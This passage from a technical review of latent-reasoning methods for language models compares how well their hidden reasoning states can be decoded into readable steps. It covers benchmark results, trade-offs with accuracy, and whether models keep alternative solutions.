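| 30+40=60 | no | 67 | 80 |
| 40+30=70 | yes | 0 | 60 |

The wrong step shares four of its five words with the reference, three of its four word pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word sequences. BLEU-4 multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.67. The correct step scores zero because it shares no triple with the reference. The problem is less extreme in long passages, but one wrong brand name would still barely change the score of a fifty-word caption.

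A language model can judge meaning more flexibly. Shen and colleagues, who developed Heima, had GPT-4o rate each decoded passage from 1 to 5, and Zhao and colleagues used the same instructions for SELR. GPT-4o receives the image, the question, the decoded text and the reference. A 5 means the two texts are nearly identical, a 4 means they differ slightly, and a 3 means they share key elements but differ clearly, with significant factual errors or missing details. The rating still measures closeness to the reference, so a sound explanation that uses different reasoning could get a low score.

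The two kinds of measure differ on which passages decode best. Heima's captions score higher than its reasoning passages on BLEU-4 (12.8 vs. 11.2) but lower on GPT-4o's ratings (2.7 vs. 3.2). SELR shows the same reversal. Perhaps captions use more standard phrasing, which gives them more word overlap even when the details are wrong.

### SELR against Heima

For each type of passage, the table takes the SELR variant with the highest GPT-4o rating:

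| Passage | Measure | Heima | SELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | GPT-4o rating | 4.1 | 4.30 |
| | BLEU-4 | 15.9 | 19.95 |
| | ROUGE-L | 41.6 | 44.60 |
| | BERTScore | 73.4 | 77.19 |
| Caption | GPT-4o rating | 2.7 | 3.27 |
| | BLEU-4 | 12.8 | 18.42 |
| | ROUGE-L | 37.9 | 43.01 |
| | BERTScore | 71.4 | 75.09 |
| Reasoning | GPT-4o rating | 3.2 | 3.42 |
| | BLEU-4 | 11.2 | 11.37 |
| | ROUGE-L | 32.7 | 32.08 |
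| | BERTScore | 66.6 | 66.83 |

SELR outperforms Heima most clearly on captions. On reasoning passages, which matter most to anyone who wants to know how a model got its answer, the automatic scores are almost tied, and SELR is slightly behind on ROUGE-L. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say that SELR consistently outperforms Heima on every type of passage.

SELR did this with a 3-billion-parameter decoder that isn't given the question, whereas Heima's three decoders are all much larger and do get the question. SELR's 4.30 for summaries is therefore more impressive than its small lead over Heima suggests.

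But the comparison can't show that training for decodability caused the lead. Zhao and colleagues retrained Heima on their own 3B base model to compare answer accuracy, but the decoding scores they list for Heima are identical to those in its original paper, so they probably copied them. If so, the Heima scores come from an 11-billion-parameter reasoning model and a separate test set of 4,300 examples, while SELR's come from a different base model and a test set of about 5,000. Both test sets come from LLaVA-CoT-100k, but the different base models, training settings and test examples could each explain some of the gap.

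Both sets of results also lack a baseline for what a decoder can write without the right state. One could give the decoder a state from a different image and score its output the same way. If captions still got a rating of 2.5, most of Heima's 2.7 would come from generic text. In the abstract of Heima's 2026 version, Shen and colleagues say the reconstructions show that compression loses very little information. The 2025 version's caption rating of 2.7 is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for visual detail.

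### Could earlier latent models be decoded at all?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered most of the correct solutions from both Coconut and CODI. Under their strictest test, they verified 67% for Coconut on GPT-2 without a reference. Zhao and colleagues write that earlier methods such as Coconut, CoLaR and CODI "cannot decode their representations at all", which is wrong for Coconut and CODI. They themselves say in their introduction that one can look up the text tokens nearest to a latent state, though they consider the result hard to read.

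A narrower, more reasonable claim is that Coconut and CODI don't come with a decoder that writes out full steps, and that projection gives fragments that a person or a program has to assemble. Assembling them works for short equations, where four operators and a handful of numbers leave few possibilities. No one has shown that it would work for a caption several sentences long, and it probably wouldn't.

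Zhao and colleagues report decoding scores only for images, so the arithmetic results don't show how much more decodable SELR's states are. Running Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search on the arithmetic model, or checking its decoded equations with a program, would give a figure to compare with the 65–93%.

### Decoders trained afterwards

A decoder trained on frozen states can miss information they contain. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, an informal write-up, describes a language model trained to answer questions about the latent states of a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. Its answers about those states were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the CODI model was thinking about, it replied with 72, the final answer.

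The states probably held more than the decoder recovered. In the same notes, vocabulary projection gave the correct numbers and operations much higher probabilities than incorrect ones. This is compatible with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that operators rarely reach the top ten, since a plus sign can rank above a minus sign without being in the top ten. iter.ca attributes the decoder's failure to its training tasks, which all involved the final answer, such as predicting it early or estimating how removing a step would affect it. A decoder can do well on such tasks by learning to find the answer in the states and ignoring the steps, so its failure is weak evidence about how decodable the states were.

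Joint training changes both the states and the decoder. To isolate the change in the states, researchers could train two reasoning models that differ only in the decoding loss, freeze both, and fit a new decoder to each with the same architecture, inputs and training data:

gain in decodability = score of the new decoder on states trained with the decoding loss − score of the new decoder on states trained without it

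No such direct comparison seems to have been published. Chen and colleagues used part of the design, a single decoder shared across several frozen models, but one decoder may suit some models' states better than others. GSM8k-Aug would suit a first comparison because a program can check each decoded equation and the CODI and SIM-CoT models are already available. Those two models were trained separately, so any difference between them might partly reflect the training runs. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would show how much.

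## Which design choices shift the balance between accuracy and decodability?

The decoder's size, the form of the decoding loss and the kind of latent state all affect accuracy, but few papers also report how the same change affects decoding. SELR reports both for its image models, and the slight trade-off between them is probably noise. The conflict is clearest in a system that reasons in sentence embeddings, where the embeddings that store a step most exactly give the worst answers. With one exception, the models below have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

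### A larger decoder

Wei and colleagues trained CODI on Llama 3.2 1B with SIM-CoT decoders of three sizes.

| Decoder | GSM8k | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 11.9% | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| 1B | 56.1% | 12.7% | 96.2% | 61.5% |
| 3B | 50.4% | 11.6% | 95.6% | 59.8% |
| 8B | 50.0% | 11.7% | 94.2% | 56.8% |

On GSM8k, the model with the 3B decoder solved 75 fewer problems than the one with the 1B decoder, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. It's less certain that large decoders are worse than none. The models with the 3B and 8B decoders solved 30 and 36 fewer problems than the model with no decoder, and chance could produce differences of about that size.

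Wei and colleagues suggest that very large decoders may make training harder or fit the reasoning model poorly. The 1B decoder and the reasoning model come from the same original model, so they already represent text in similar ways. A larger decoder uses longer vectors and may need an extra layer to convert the states.

Their other results are evidence against a simple effect of decoder size. Decoders of 3B and 8B raised GSM8k accuracy when the reasoning model was equally large, so the problem appears only when the decoder is larger than the reasoning model. A poor match between the two models could explain this. Another possible explanation is that a larger decoder is better at guessing the rest of a step from its first few tokens. If it relies less on the latent state, the decoding loss puts less pressure on that state to hold information, and accuracy should drift back towards the level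 without a decoder.

Training the 1B model with a 1B decoder behind a newly added conversion layer would help separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the decoder's size. The mismatch would be the likely cause if accuracy fell, and the decoder's size if it did not.

These figures cover only accuracy, and a larger decoder might still decode the states better. But the states can be trained with one decoder and decoded later with another. One could train with the 1B decoder, freeze the states and then fit an 8B decoder to them, as Heima does, without changing the answers.

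### One step at a time or the whole chain

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy and decoding for three versions of SELR on images. The single-stage version uses the whole-chain loss, and the two-stage versions use the single-step loss with either equal or doubling chances. The table also shows the average accuracy without MM-Vet, the benchmark on which latent reasoning lowered scores most.

| Version | Accuracy, six benchmarks | Accuracy without MM-Vet | GPT-4o rating of decoded chain | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
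|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 63.72% | 68.08% | 3.25 | 19.72 | 70.01 |
| Two-stage, equal chances | 63.47% | 68.37% | 3.44 | 20.07 | 69.86 |
| Two-stage, doubling chances | 63.31% | 68.75% | 3.46 | 20.10 | 69.92 |

The single-stage version scores 0.4 points higher on accuracy and 0.2 points lower on GPT-4o's five-point scale. However, the accuracy ranking reverses when MM-Vet is excluded.

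Zhao and colleagues also trained all three versions from a second starting model that had already learned to write out the three passages. The doubling version came first, with 63.01%, and the single-stage version last, with 62.48%. That order also depends on MM-Vet, since without it the single-stage version leads 68.1% to 67.5%. Accuracy differences this small and unstable are most likely noise.

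The decoding difference is less likely to be due to chance because the test set is large, but only GPT-4o's rating shows a clear gap, and BERTScore slightly favors the single-stage version. Zhao and colleagues also measured decoding on separate models, which they retrained on 95% of the data to keep the rest for testing. As a result, no model here has both an accuracy and a decoding score.

The gap may also come from the way the model reads the states. The single-stage model writes all three passages in one go, so an early mistake can affect everything after it, while the two-stage models write each passage separately. Without new decoders fitted to frozen states from both kinds of model, it's unclear whether the states themselves differ.

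### Changes to SELR on arithmetic

For arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy but no decoding scores. They changed one part of the two-stage version at a time:

| Version | GSM8k | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full two-stage SELR | 42.46% | 49.67% | 9.78% | 81.67% |
| Equal chances for each step | 37.30% | 46.00% | 8.34% | 76.11% |
| No single-step loss in the first stage | 37.98% | 52.67% | 8.34% | 76.11% |
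| Variable number of states | 38.36% | 58.33% | 8.72% | 74.44% |

(The second and third rows match exactly on GSM-Hard and MultiArith, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

Favoring later steps helped on all four tests, perhaps because those steps are harder, as Zhao and colleagues argue. Another likely reason is that the last equation usually contains the answer. In Carmen's problem, the doubling rule favors 30+40=70, so the decoding loss partly acts as extra training on the answer, 70. If that explains the gain, the gain isn't evidence that readable intermediate steps help.

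Training order also affects accuracy, but it explains only part of the 7.4-point lead that two-stage SELR has over the single-stage version on GSM8k. The two-stage version also trains for 15 epochs instead of ten, and it still leads by 3.0 points when the single-step loss is removed from its first stage. The remaining 4.5 points come from learning single steps before whole chains.

The variable-length result needs the most careful interpretation. This version trains with one state per written step but has no way to determine how many a new problem needs, so Zhao and colleagues tried one to five states and reported the best score for each test, which they describe as an upper bound. One state worked best on SVAMP, which makes sense because its problems are so short.

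| States used at test time | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.33% | 61.11% |
| 2 | 39.00% | 74.44% |
| 3 | 32.00% | 65.56% |
| 4 | 29.33% | 56.11% |
| 5 | 26.33% | 52.78% |

Using two states for every problem would give 36.62% accuracy on GSM8k and 39.00% on SVAMP, and lower accuracy than fixed-length SELR on all four tests. The apparent nine-point gain on SVAMP therefore depends on knowing in advance that the problems are short.

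Extra states probably hurt because this model was never trained on what to do after the last step. Using a fixed number of states, as in SIM-CoT, makes the model more reliable, but the readout is messier and contains repeated results.

### How many states

Increasing the number of latent states from six to eight didn't help SELR on GSM8k, but in the same short training runs it raised MultiArith accuracy from 61.1% to 70.0%. Wei and colleagues tried up to eight latents on GPT-2 and report that SIM-CoT stayed stable and kept improving, unlike Coconut. They give only the best result for each setting, so the comparison doesn't show how often runs fail.

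Adding latent tokens can also make a decoding loss harder to optimize. *LPG* (2026) reports this for an explanation loss on two latent stages of a guardrail model, which checks text against a policy and gives a verdict. Each extra token added another pass through the model. The final model used four tokens for the first stage and six for the second. Its accuracy was 72.19%, 0.92 points below written reasoning, and it ran about 4.8 times faster.

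### The weight on the decoding loss

Varying λ would measure the trade-off most directly, but Zhao and colleagues report results for SELR only with both weights at 1.0.

SELR's image models include a small experiment of this kind. Moving from equal to doubling chances changes the weight on each passage but not the total.

| Passage | Weight relative to equal chances | Rating, equal chances | Rating, doubling chances |
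|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.43 | 4.30 | 4.24 |
| Caption | 0.86 | 3.27 | 3.26 |
| Reasoning | 1.71 | 3.38 | 3.42 |

Every rating moves in the expected direction, but only slightly. Cutting the summary's weight by more than half lowered its rating by 0.06 points. This suggests that λ = 1 is well past the range where decodability responds strongly to the weight, and that a smaller λ might preserve most of it. The evidence is indirect because one network decodes all three passages, so training on one may help it decode the others, and because no passage's weight came close to zero.

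Other parts of the objective may matter more for accuracy than λ does. *LPG* has a term that matches the model's hidden states at the answer to those of a teacher that reasons in text. Removing it lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, more than any other change. CODI's similar term, applied at the colon, was about as important.

### Moving states closer to words

Instead of adjusting the loss, one can change the state itself. Wei and colleagues tried a simple version with soft thinking, a method that needs no training. The output layer turns the latent state z into probabilities over the vocabulary, and the method averages the token embeddings using those probabilities. It then mixes the average with the original state:

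new state = αz + β × (average embedding)

The mixed states should lie closer to the embeddings of actual words. On GPT-2 with SIM-CoT, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points across the four arithmetic tests. These gains are too small to mean much, but they suggest that moving the states slightly closer to word embeddings doesn't reduce accuracy. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the mixed states were easier to read.

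Chang, Bai and colleagues also changed states without retraining the model. They projected stored latent states along directions their probes had identified, and report that this improved reasoning.

How latent states are built can greatly affect accuracy. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* has a final training stage that fuses information from different sources into each latent token. An 8B model scored about 69% with the full method but only 45.3% without this stage, which was worse than a version that used plain pause tokens instead of latent reasoning (61.6%). These results don't show whether the fused states are easier to decode.

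### Discrete codes

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, bring back the choice of token that Coconut removed, but with a new vocabulary. Their system, DLR (discrete latent reasoning), reasons in codes from a list of 10,000:

1. A program renders each written solution as an image, and an encoder designed for reading documents compresses the image into a few vectors.
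2. The system replaces each vector with the nearest one in its list of codes. A decoder learns to write out the solution from these codes, and training adjusts the codes to make that possible.
3. The codes join the reasoning model's vocabulary. The model learns to predict the codes for a solution and then the answer, much as it would predict text.
4. Reinforcement learning follows. The model tries each problem 32 times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

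Most of the readability comes from the second step, before the reasoning model learns to use the codes. The decoder keeps training in the third step, but its gradient doesn't reach the reasoning model, so the decoding loss doesn't interfere with the answer loss when that model's weights are updated.

The fourth step rewards readable codes. The decoder turns each attempt into text, and a separate frozen model answers the question given that text. If that model answers correctly, the attempt earns a bonus worth a quarter of the reward for a correct answer. With the Qwen3-VL-4B model, the bonus raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3% on GSM8k and from 16.2% to 18.3% on GSM-Hard. The spread over five random seeds was under half a percentage point, so these gains are more reliable than most in this field.

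This is good evidence that rewarding useful decoded text can help accuracy. It's weaker evidence about decodability, because the second model is also given the question and could often solve it without the decoded text. Chang, Liu and colleagues give examples of the decoded text but don't score it, so we can't tell whether the bonus improved the text.

DLR is still far less accurate than written reasoning on most models. With the 4B model, written reasoning scored 81.2% on GSM8k using 127 tokens, while DLR used between six and seven codes. DLR was also tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

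| Model | Written reasoning | DLR before reinforcement learning | Full DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.2% | 29.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 55.8% | 35.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.4% | 39.8% | 54.0% |

DLR used fewer than 30 codes per problem, compared with around 300 tokens for written reasoning. It beat written reasoning at 2B parameters but trailed it by 15 points at 8B. The models that used written reasoning were not trained with reinforcement learning, so a fairer comparison would probably favor written reasoning more.

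The comparison with other latent methods is less convincing. On GSM8k with Llama 3.2 1B, DLR scored 43.4%. The DLR paper lists CODI at 13.3%, a figure taken from earlier work, but the original CODI paper reports 55.6%. The solutions used for DLR contain full sentences, which are harder to learn from than bare equations, but that is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap between the two CODI results.

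Shorter code sequences lower accuracy. Halving the font size in the images shortened the average sequence from 5.2 codes to 2.8, and average accuracy before reinforcement learning fell from 57.3% to 51.7%. A longer list of codes helped up to 10,000 entries but not beyond.

The decoded text is readable but unreliable. In one example, the name Eliza becomes Ethan, and in another, meters become miles. Some loss of detail is unavoidable. A choice among 10,000 codes carries at most 13.3 bits, so six and a half codes carry at most about 86 bits, little more than the maximum for five GPT-2 tokens. That isn't enough to record every detail of a solution written in sentences, and the decoder has to fill in the rest without seeing the question.

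Some of these errors change the mathematics, although Chang, Liu and colleagues call them inconsequential. One GSM-Hard problem asks how many years a lemon tree will take to make money if it costs $90 to plant and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year. The decoded text multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12. The model's answer of one year is correct, but it doesn't follow from those steps.

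### Sentence embeddings

*Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses one vector per sentence. GPT-2 first learns to compress text into a vector and to write a sentence from that vector. A second GPT-2, the reasoning model, reads the question and predicts the vector for each reasoning step in turn. The decoder turns the last vector into the answer, so the system gives no answer if the decoder can't read that vector.

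Unlike SIM-CoT's decoder, this one stays frozen while the reasoning model learns, so the reasoning model has to produce vectors that the decoder already reads well. (Small conversion layers between the two can still change.)

Hwang and colleagues compared two main kinds of vector. A reconstructive vector encodes a step so that the decoder can reproduce it. A predictive vector encodes the question and the steps so far so that the decoder can write the next step. They also tried a predictive vector with an extra loss that pulls it towards the reconstructive one.

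The reconstructive vectors are extremely readable. Given the vector for a true step, the decoder reproduced the step exactly between 98.5% and 100% of the time. They were also the worst of the three for reasoning on most tests:

| Method | GSM8k | CommonsenseQA | ProsQA | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 18.7% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 36.8% |
| Reconstructive vectors | 29.6% | 27.5% | 86.0% | 30.8% |
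| Predictive vectors | 37.4% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 70.5% |
| Predictive, pulled towards reconstructive | 38.3% | 35.5% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| Written reasoning | 43.4% | 35.7% | 77.5% | 84.3% |

(CommonsenseQA has everyday multiple-choice questions, and Blocksworld has planning problems about moving blocks.)

On Blocksworld, reconstructive vectors did worse than no reasoning, probably because a vector can store a sentence well and still be hard to predict. The reasoning model has to produce the vector before the step exists, and small errors may matter more when the vector encodes exact wording. Chen and colleagues' averages of token embeddings seem to have had the same weakness.

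The near-perfect reconstruction applies to vectors made from actual sentences, not to those the reasoning model predicts. The comparison therefore shows that a space designed for exact readability can be poor for reasoning, but not that the predicted states were more readable.

Pulling states towards reconstructive vectors raised accuracy on Blocksworld by ten points, lowered it on ProsQA by eleven, and changed it little on the other two tasks. So the effect on accuracy of anchoring a state to the wording of a step seems to depend on the task.

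Hwang and colleagues also tested a stricter setup that decodes each vector into a sentence and re-encodes that sentence before the next step, so a reader sees exactly the text that the model uses to continue. The best GSM8k score was 40.3% with this setup and 38.3% when the vectors were fed back directly. On CommonsenseQA, the best scores were 40.3% and 37.0%, respectively. Feeding the vectors back directly scored one point higher on ProsQA and four and a half points higher on Blocksworld.

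The main drawback of decoding and re-encoding is the extra computation. On Blocksworld, it took 52.3 billion arithmetic operations per problem, compared with 28.6 billion for the direct route and 58.7 billion for written reasoning, so full readability eliminated most of the reduction in computation. But accuracy fell less with decoding and re-encoding when Hwang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors, because converting a vector to words removes small errors that could otherwise build up.

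Decoded steps can be readable without forming a good argument. In one example, the question is why a hungry person would go fishing. The decoded steps include the claims that fishing is common among people who enjoy the outdoors and that people do it for fun, but the model then picks "catching fish". GPT-4o mostly rated decoded chains above 3 out of 5, but below written reasoning, with the largest gap in soundness.

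These experiments also test the mismatch explanation for SIM-CoT's decoder sizes. Hwang and colleagues paired a small GPT-2 decoder with a medium GPT-2 reasoning model. The reasoning model scored 42.2% on GSM8k, 5.5 points below written reasoning at the medium size. The gap was between five and six points for a matched pair of small models, so the mismatch had little effect here, but this decoder was smaller than the reasoning model and frozen.

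Almost all of these results come from the smallest GPT-2, and Hwang and colleagues say the gap between latent and written reasoning often grew with larger models. Their system decides when to stop by checking each vector for an answer, which avoids the stopping problem SELR had.

### Latent exploration, then written checking

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, keep most of the reasoning in text. Their model starts with a short latent phase, which remains available to it as it writes out a solution. Unlike the other studies, they tested models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

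The simplest version needs no training and uses a fixed matrix to convert each hidden state into the next input. The model switches to text when the output layer's top token for the state is an end marker or when the layer spreads its probability very widely over the vocabulary. The trained version learns the conversion and when to stop.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025 (competition problems), MATH-500 and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Token counts include the latent steps.

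| Method | AIME 2025 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens | GPQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 70.0% | 15,730 | 93.4% | 3,472 | 62.6% | 6,301 |
| Written, trained on the same data | 73.3% | 12,687 | 94.0% | 3,014 | 61.1% | 5,885 |
| LaTER without training | 73.3% | 10,661 | 97.2% | 2,887 | 60.6% | 4,445 |
| LaTER with training | 80.0% | 10,575 | 96.4% | 2,541 | 63.1% | 3,885 |

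The trained version of LaTER beat the original model on all seven benchmarks that Li, Wang and colleagues used, with 20% to 38% fewer tokens. Its ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only three of the 30 problems, or two compared with the model trained on the same data. Results without training were less consistent. The 32B model's accuracy on MATH-500, for example, fell from 97.6% to 93.6%.

LaTER saves far fewer tokens than SELR or DLR, which replace nearly all the text, but it gives the reader a full written solution thousands of tokens long. Its latent phase is short, averaging 41 steps in the training examples, but it comes first and may determine the approach the text follows. Vocabulary projection reveals little about this phase, because the early states mostly project to blanks and line breaks, and later ones often to end markers.

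LaTER has no loss that requires its latent states to be readable, but its training data would make one easy to add. Each example includes a few sentences that outline the solution, and the length of this outline sets the number of latent steps. A decoder could learn to recover the outline from those steps. Training the 14B model with and without this decoding loss would test the combined objective on much harder problems than GSM8k.

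## Does tying each state to one written step cost the model alternative solutions?

Tying each latent state to one written step probably doesn't eliminate many alternative solutions, based on the evidence so far. A state might hold several candidate steps at once, and training it to decode to only one could remove the others. But adding SIM-CoT's decoding loss to CODI didn't reduce the variety of the model's answers, and latent models built on pretrained language models often show no sign of holding alternatives. The clearest signs of parallel search come from very small models trained from scratch on logic puzzles.

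### Two orders and two branches

Carmen's problem can be solved by starting with either the crosswords (10×3=30) or the sudokus (5×8=40), and the last step is 30+40=70 in both cases. A written solution has to put one of them first, but z₁ could hold information about both. If the training solution starts with the crosswords, SIM-CoT's decoder has to recover 10×3=30 from z₁, and information in z₁ about 5×8=40 doesn't lower that step's loss.

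Losing the second order would do no harm here, because both orders lead to 70. Alternatives matter more when some of them are dead ends. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) gives a small example in the style of ProsQA. Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The model must answer whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. If it writes "Rex is a zug", it has reached a dead end. Breadth-first search avoids this by following every branch one step before it follows any branch further.

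Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut does something similar. They stopped the latent loop early, made the model continue in words and recorded the probability of each concept it might name next. In one puzzle, the most probable concept after one latent state was "lempus", at 0.33. After two states, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87. The model could reach "rorpus" only through a different first step, "grimpus", so the first state hadn't committed it to "lempus". Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first state and more concentrated after the second.

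A model that is merely unsure would also spread its probability. Coconut's high score on ProsQA also doesn't depend on feeding candidates back through the loop. When Hao and colleagues replaced the latent states with identical pause tokens, with the same training schedule, accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 97.0% for Coconut and 77.5% for written reasoning. The model can still compute at the pause tokens, but their input is the same for every puzzle.

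### How one vector could hold a search

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer model can search this way. Their construction gives each concept an embedding of length 1, at right angles to all the others. After c steps, the latent state is:

z_c = (1/√n) × (sum of the embeddings of all n concepts reachable within c steps)

For Rex, it works like this:

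1. The first layer gathers the two concepts in each statement, such as "dax" and "wug", into one position.
2. The second layer compares the current state with the first concept of each statement. If the state contains "dax", it adds "wug" and "zug".
3. A filter removes concepts with very small weights and gives the rest equal weight.
4. After three steps, the state contains Rex, dax, wug, zug and blicket, each with weight 1/√5, or about 0.45. The model compares this state with the two possible answers. Blicket scores 0.45 and gorple scores 0.

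Latent reasoning needs only as many steps as the longest path through the puzzle. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps in the best known method grows with the square of the number of concepts. Zhu and colleagues haven't proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and they list this as future work.

They also trained two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps. Coconut solved almost all of the puzzles. Models that wrote out their reasoning solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve, while guessing would solve 50%.

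### What a loss on one step rewards

Asking for one step doesn't always favor a state that holds only that step. Suppose a share s of the training solutions to problems like Carmen's start with the crosswords, and nothing in the question shows which order a given solution uses. If the decoder gives the crosswords-first order a probability of q, the average loss from this choice is:

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

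The loss is lowest at q = s. If the two orders are equally common, the best state lets the decoder give each a probability of one half, so the loss rewards keeping both. If every solution starts with the crosswords, the best q is 1 and the loss doesn't reward storing the other order. It doesn't penalize storing it either, as long as the decoder can ignore the extra information. GSM8k-Aug is probably closer to the second case, since written solutions tend to follow the order of the question.

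Logic puzzles are more like the first case. Early in the search, a small model can't predict which branch will reach the answer, so its best prediction of the "correct" next concept is spread over several. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of training a model to predict just one of them. After i latent states, their Coconut model had to name the ith concept on the single path in the training data. In a second version, the target was a random concept exactly i steps from the start, which explicitly rewards the model for keeping several candidates.

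Both versions almost always answered correctly, and their states looked similar. Although the first version was shown only the correct path, its states still favored other concepts at the edge of the search over concepts it had already passed. However, they favored the correct path more. At the second step, attention on statements along that path averaged 1.72, compared with 1.00 for all statements at the edge of the search and 0.03 for unreachable ones. By the fourth step, the figures were 2.23, 0.61 and 0.12.

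The mathematics of training may explain this. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyzes a simplified two-layer model and finds that the quantity controlling how strongly the model follows local connections stays bounded during training, so the model never puts so much weight on one branch that it drops the others.

This is the best evidence that training on a single path can leave alternatives in place, but the training differs from a decoding loss like SIM-CoT's. Each stage trains the model on one step and is then mostly replaced by the next stage, with earlier data mixed in only 10% of the time. SIM-CoT's loss applies to every state until training ends, which might weaken the alternatives further.

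### Sampling from latent and written prefixes

Cui and colleagues looked for alternative solutions in arithmetic, using GPT-2 with their improved version of Coconut, which can still write out the remaining steps when the latent phase stops early. For each GSM8k problem, they ran the first few steps in latent states and then sampled 100 continuations in text. For comparison, they wrote out the same number of steps in text, always taking the most likely token, before sampling another 100 continuations.

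| Steps before sampling | Distinct next steps, latent | Distinct next steps, written | At least one right answer, latent | At least one right answer, written | Majority vote, latent | Majority vote, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 | 3.68 | 82.34% | 62.17% | 44.20% | 44.12% |
| 2 | 20.38 | 3.31 | 78.62% | 55.34% | 41.70% | 44.05% |
| 3 | 20.00 | 2.73 | 75.74% | 48.30% | 39.95% | 42.71% |
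| 4 | 17.22 | 2.01 | 70.36% | 45.87% | 39.73% | 43.52% |
| 5 | 15.84 | 1.27 | 69.07% | 44.05% | 39.42% | 43.59% |

Latent prefixes leave the model many more alternative solutions than written prefixes do. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 answers was right for 82% of problems, 20 percentage points more than after one written step. But the number of problems for which the most common answer was right differed by only one out of 1,319. After five steps, the most common answer was right for 55 more problems with written prefixes than with latent ones.

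Having at least one right answer in 100 is an easy test to pass. A model that answers correctly only 2% of the time will pass it in 87% of sets of 100 answers. The extra answers are useful if a program that checks solutions, or something similar, can pick out the right one, but a majority vote can't.

Most of the variety doesn't come from alternative solutions either. After one latent step, the samples had an average of 28 distinct final answers per problem, at most one of which can be right. Some of the 19 distinct next steps may be valid alternatives, like Carmen's two orders, but many are probably mistakes.

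The comparison also puts written reasoning at a disadvantage, because all 100 written samples share the same first steps. If the model is slightly more likely to start with the crosswords, all 100 samples start that way, and if the first step is wrong, all 100 contain the error. Sampling the written prefix as well would show how much written reasoning varies when its first steps aren't fixed.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't carry out a true breadth-first search, because the number of candidates would keep growing in such a search. Instead, it rises slightly at the second step and then falls, which they take as a sign that the model is pruning. Their argument is fair for a search like the one Zhu and colleagues constructed, which never drops a concept, but it's weaker for arithmetic, where the options can run out without pruning. Once Carmen's two products are known, only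 the addition remains, so even a perfect search would have fewer next steps to consider.

### Does stronger supervision narrow the range?

Cui and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which stronger supervision makes shortcuts less common but leaves less room for alternatives. To compare methods, they kept all the reasoning latent and sampled only the final answer, 100 times.

| Method | Target for the latent states | Distinct answers, GPT-2 | Distinct answers, Llama 1B | At least one right, GPT-2 | At least one right, Llama 1B |
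|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Coconut | none | 15.84 | 10.0 | 69.07% | 59.00% |
| CODI | none before the colon | 12.96 | 6.39 | 70.43% | 73.84% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT's decoding loss | written steps | 13.57 | 7.46 | 69.60% | 72.93% |
| CoLaR | averaged token vectors | 3.21 | 7.63 | 23.28% | 33.21% |

The closest thing here to a controlled comparison is CODI with and without the decoding loss. With the loss, both base models gave slightly more distinct answers but reached at least one right answer on slightly fewer problems, by 11 or 12. Both changes are too small to mean much for one pair of separately trained models, but they show again that a model can give more distinct answers without reaching a right answer on more problems.

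These figures could miss a real loss of variety in the model's states. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI gives few distinct answers because its shortcuts take it straight from the question to one answer. If the decoding loss weakens those shortcuts, it could add variety to the answers while removing some from the states.

The evidence that tying each state to one step narrows the model's solutions comes mainly from CoLaR with GPT-2. CoLaR, introduced in *Think Silently, Think Fast* (2025), trains the model to predict averages of consecutive token vectors, one after another, along with the answer. It has no decoder that writes out steps. Cui and colleagues averaged five tokens at a time. Carmen's equations have five tokens each, so the first target would be the average of the vectors for 10, ×, 3, = and 30.

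CoLaR's target ties a state to one particular point, as did the averages that Chen and colleagues tried, whereas SIM-CoT's decoder does not. If training alternated between the two orders, a squared-distance loss would pull z₁ towards the midpoint of two averages. So there is some reason to expect CoLaR to lose alternatives that SIM-CoT keeps.

But the GPT-2 model's answers may have varied little because it learned poorly and was confident in wrong answers. It answered 18.4% of problems correctly, about as many as GPT-2 does with no reasoning, and for the typical problem it gave the same answer all 100 times. On Llama 1B, CoLaR gave more distinct answers than either version of CODI, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

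The heavy compression may partly explain the low accuracy. *Think Silently, Think Fast* reports that performance drops only 4.8% relative to written reasoning when CoLaR shortens the chain by 53.3%, or roughly two tokens per state. CoLaR can also explore different latent paths across runs because it predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state. Reinforcement learning then favors the paths that work, and this stage improved performance on the MATH benchmark by 5.36%. Cui and colleagues describe sampling only the final answer, so their counts may not include the variety in latent paths.

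### Exploration against exact calculation

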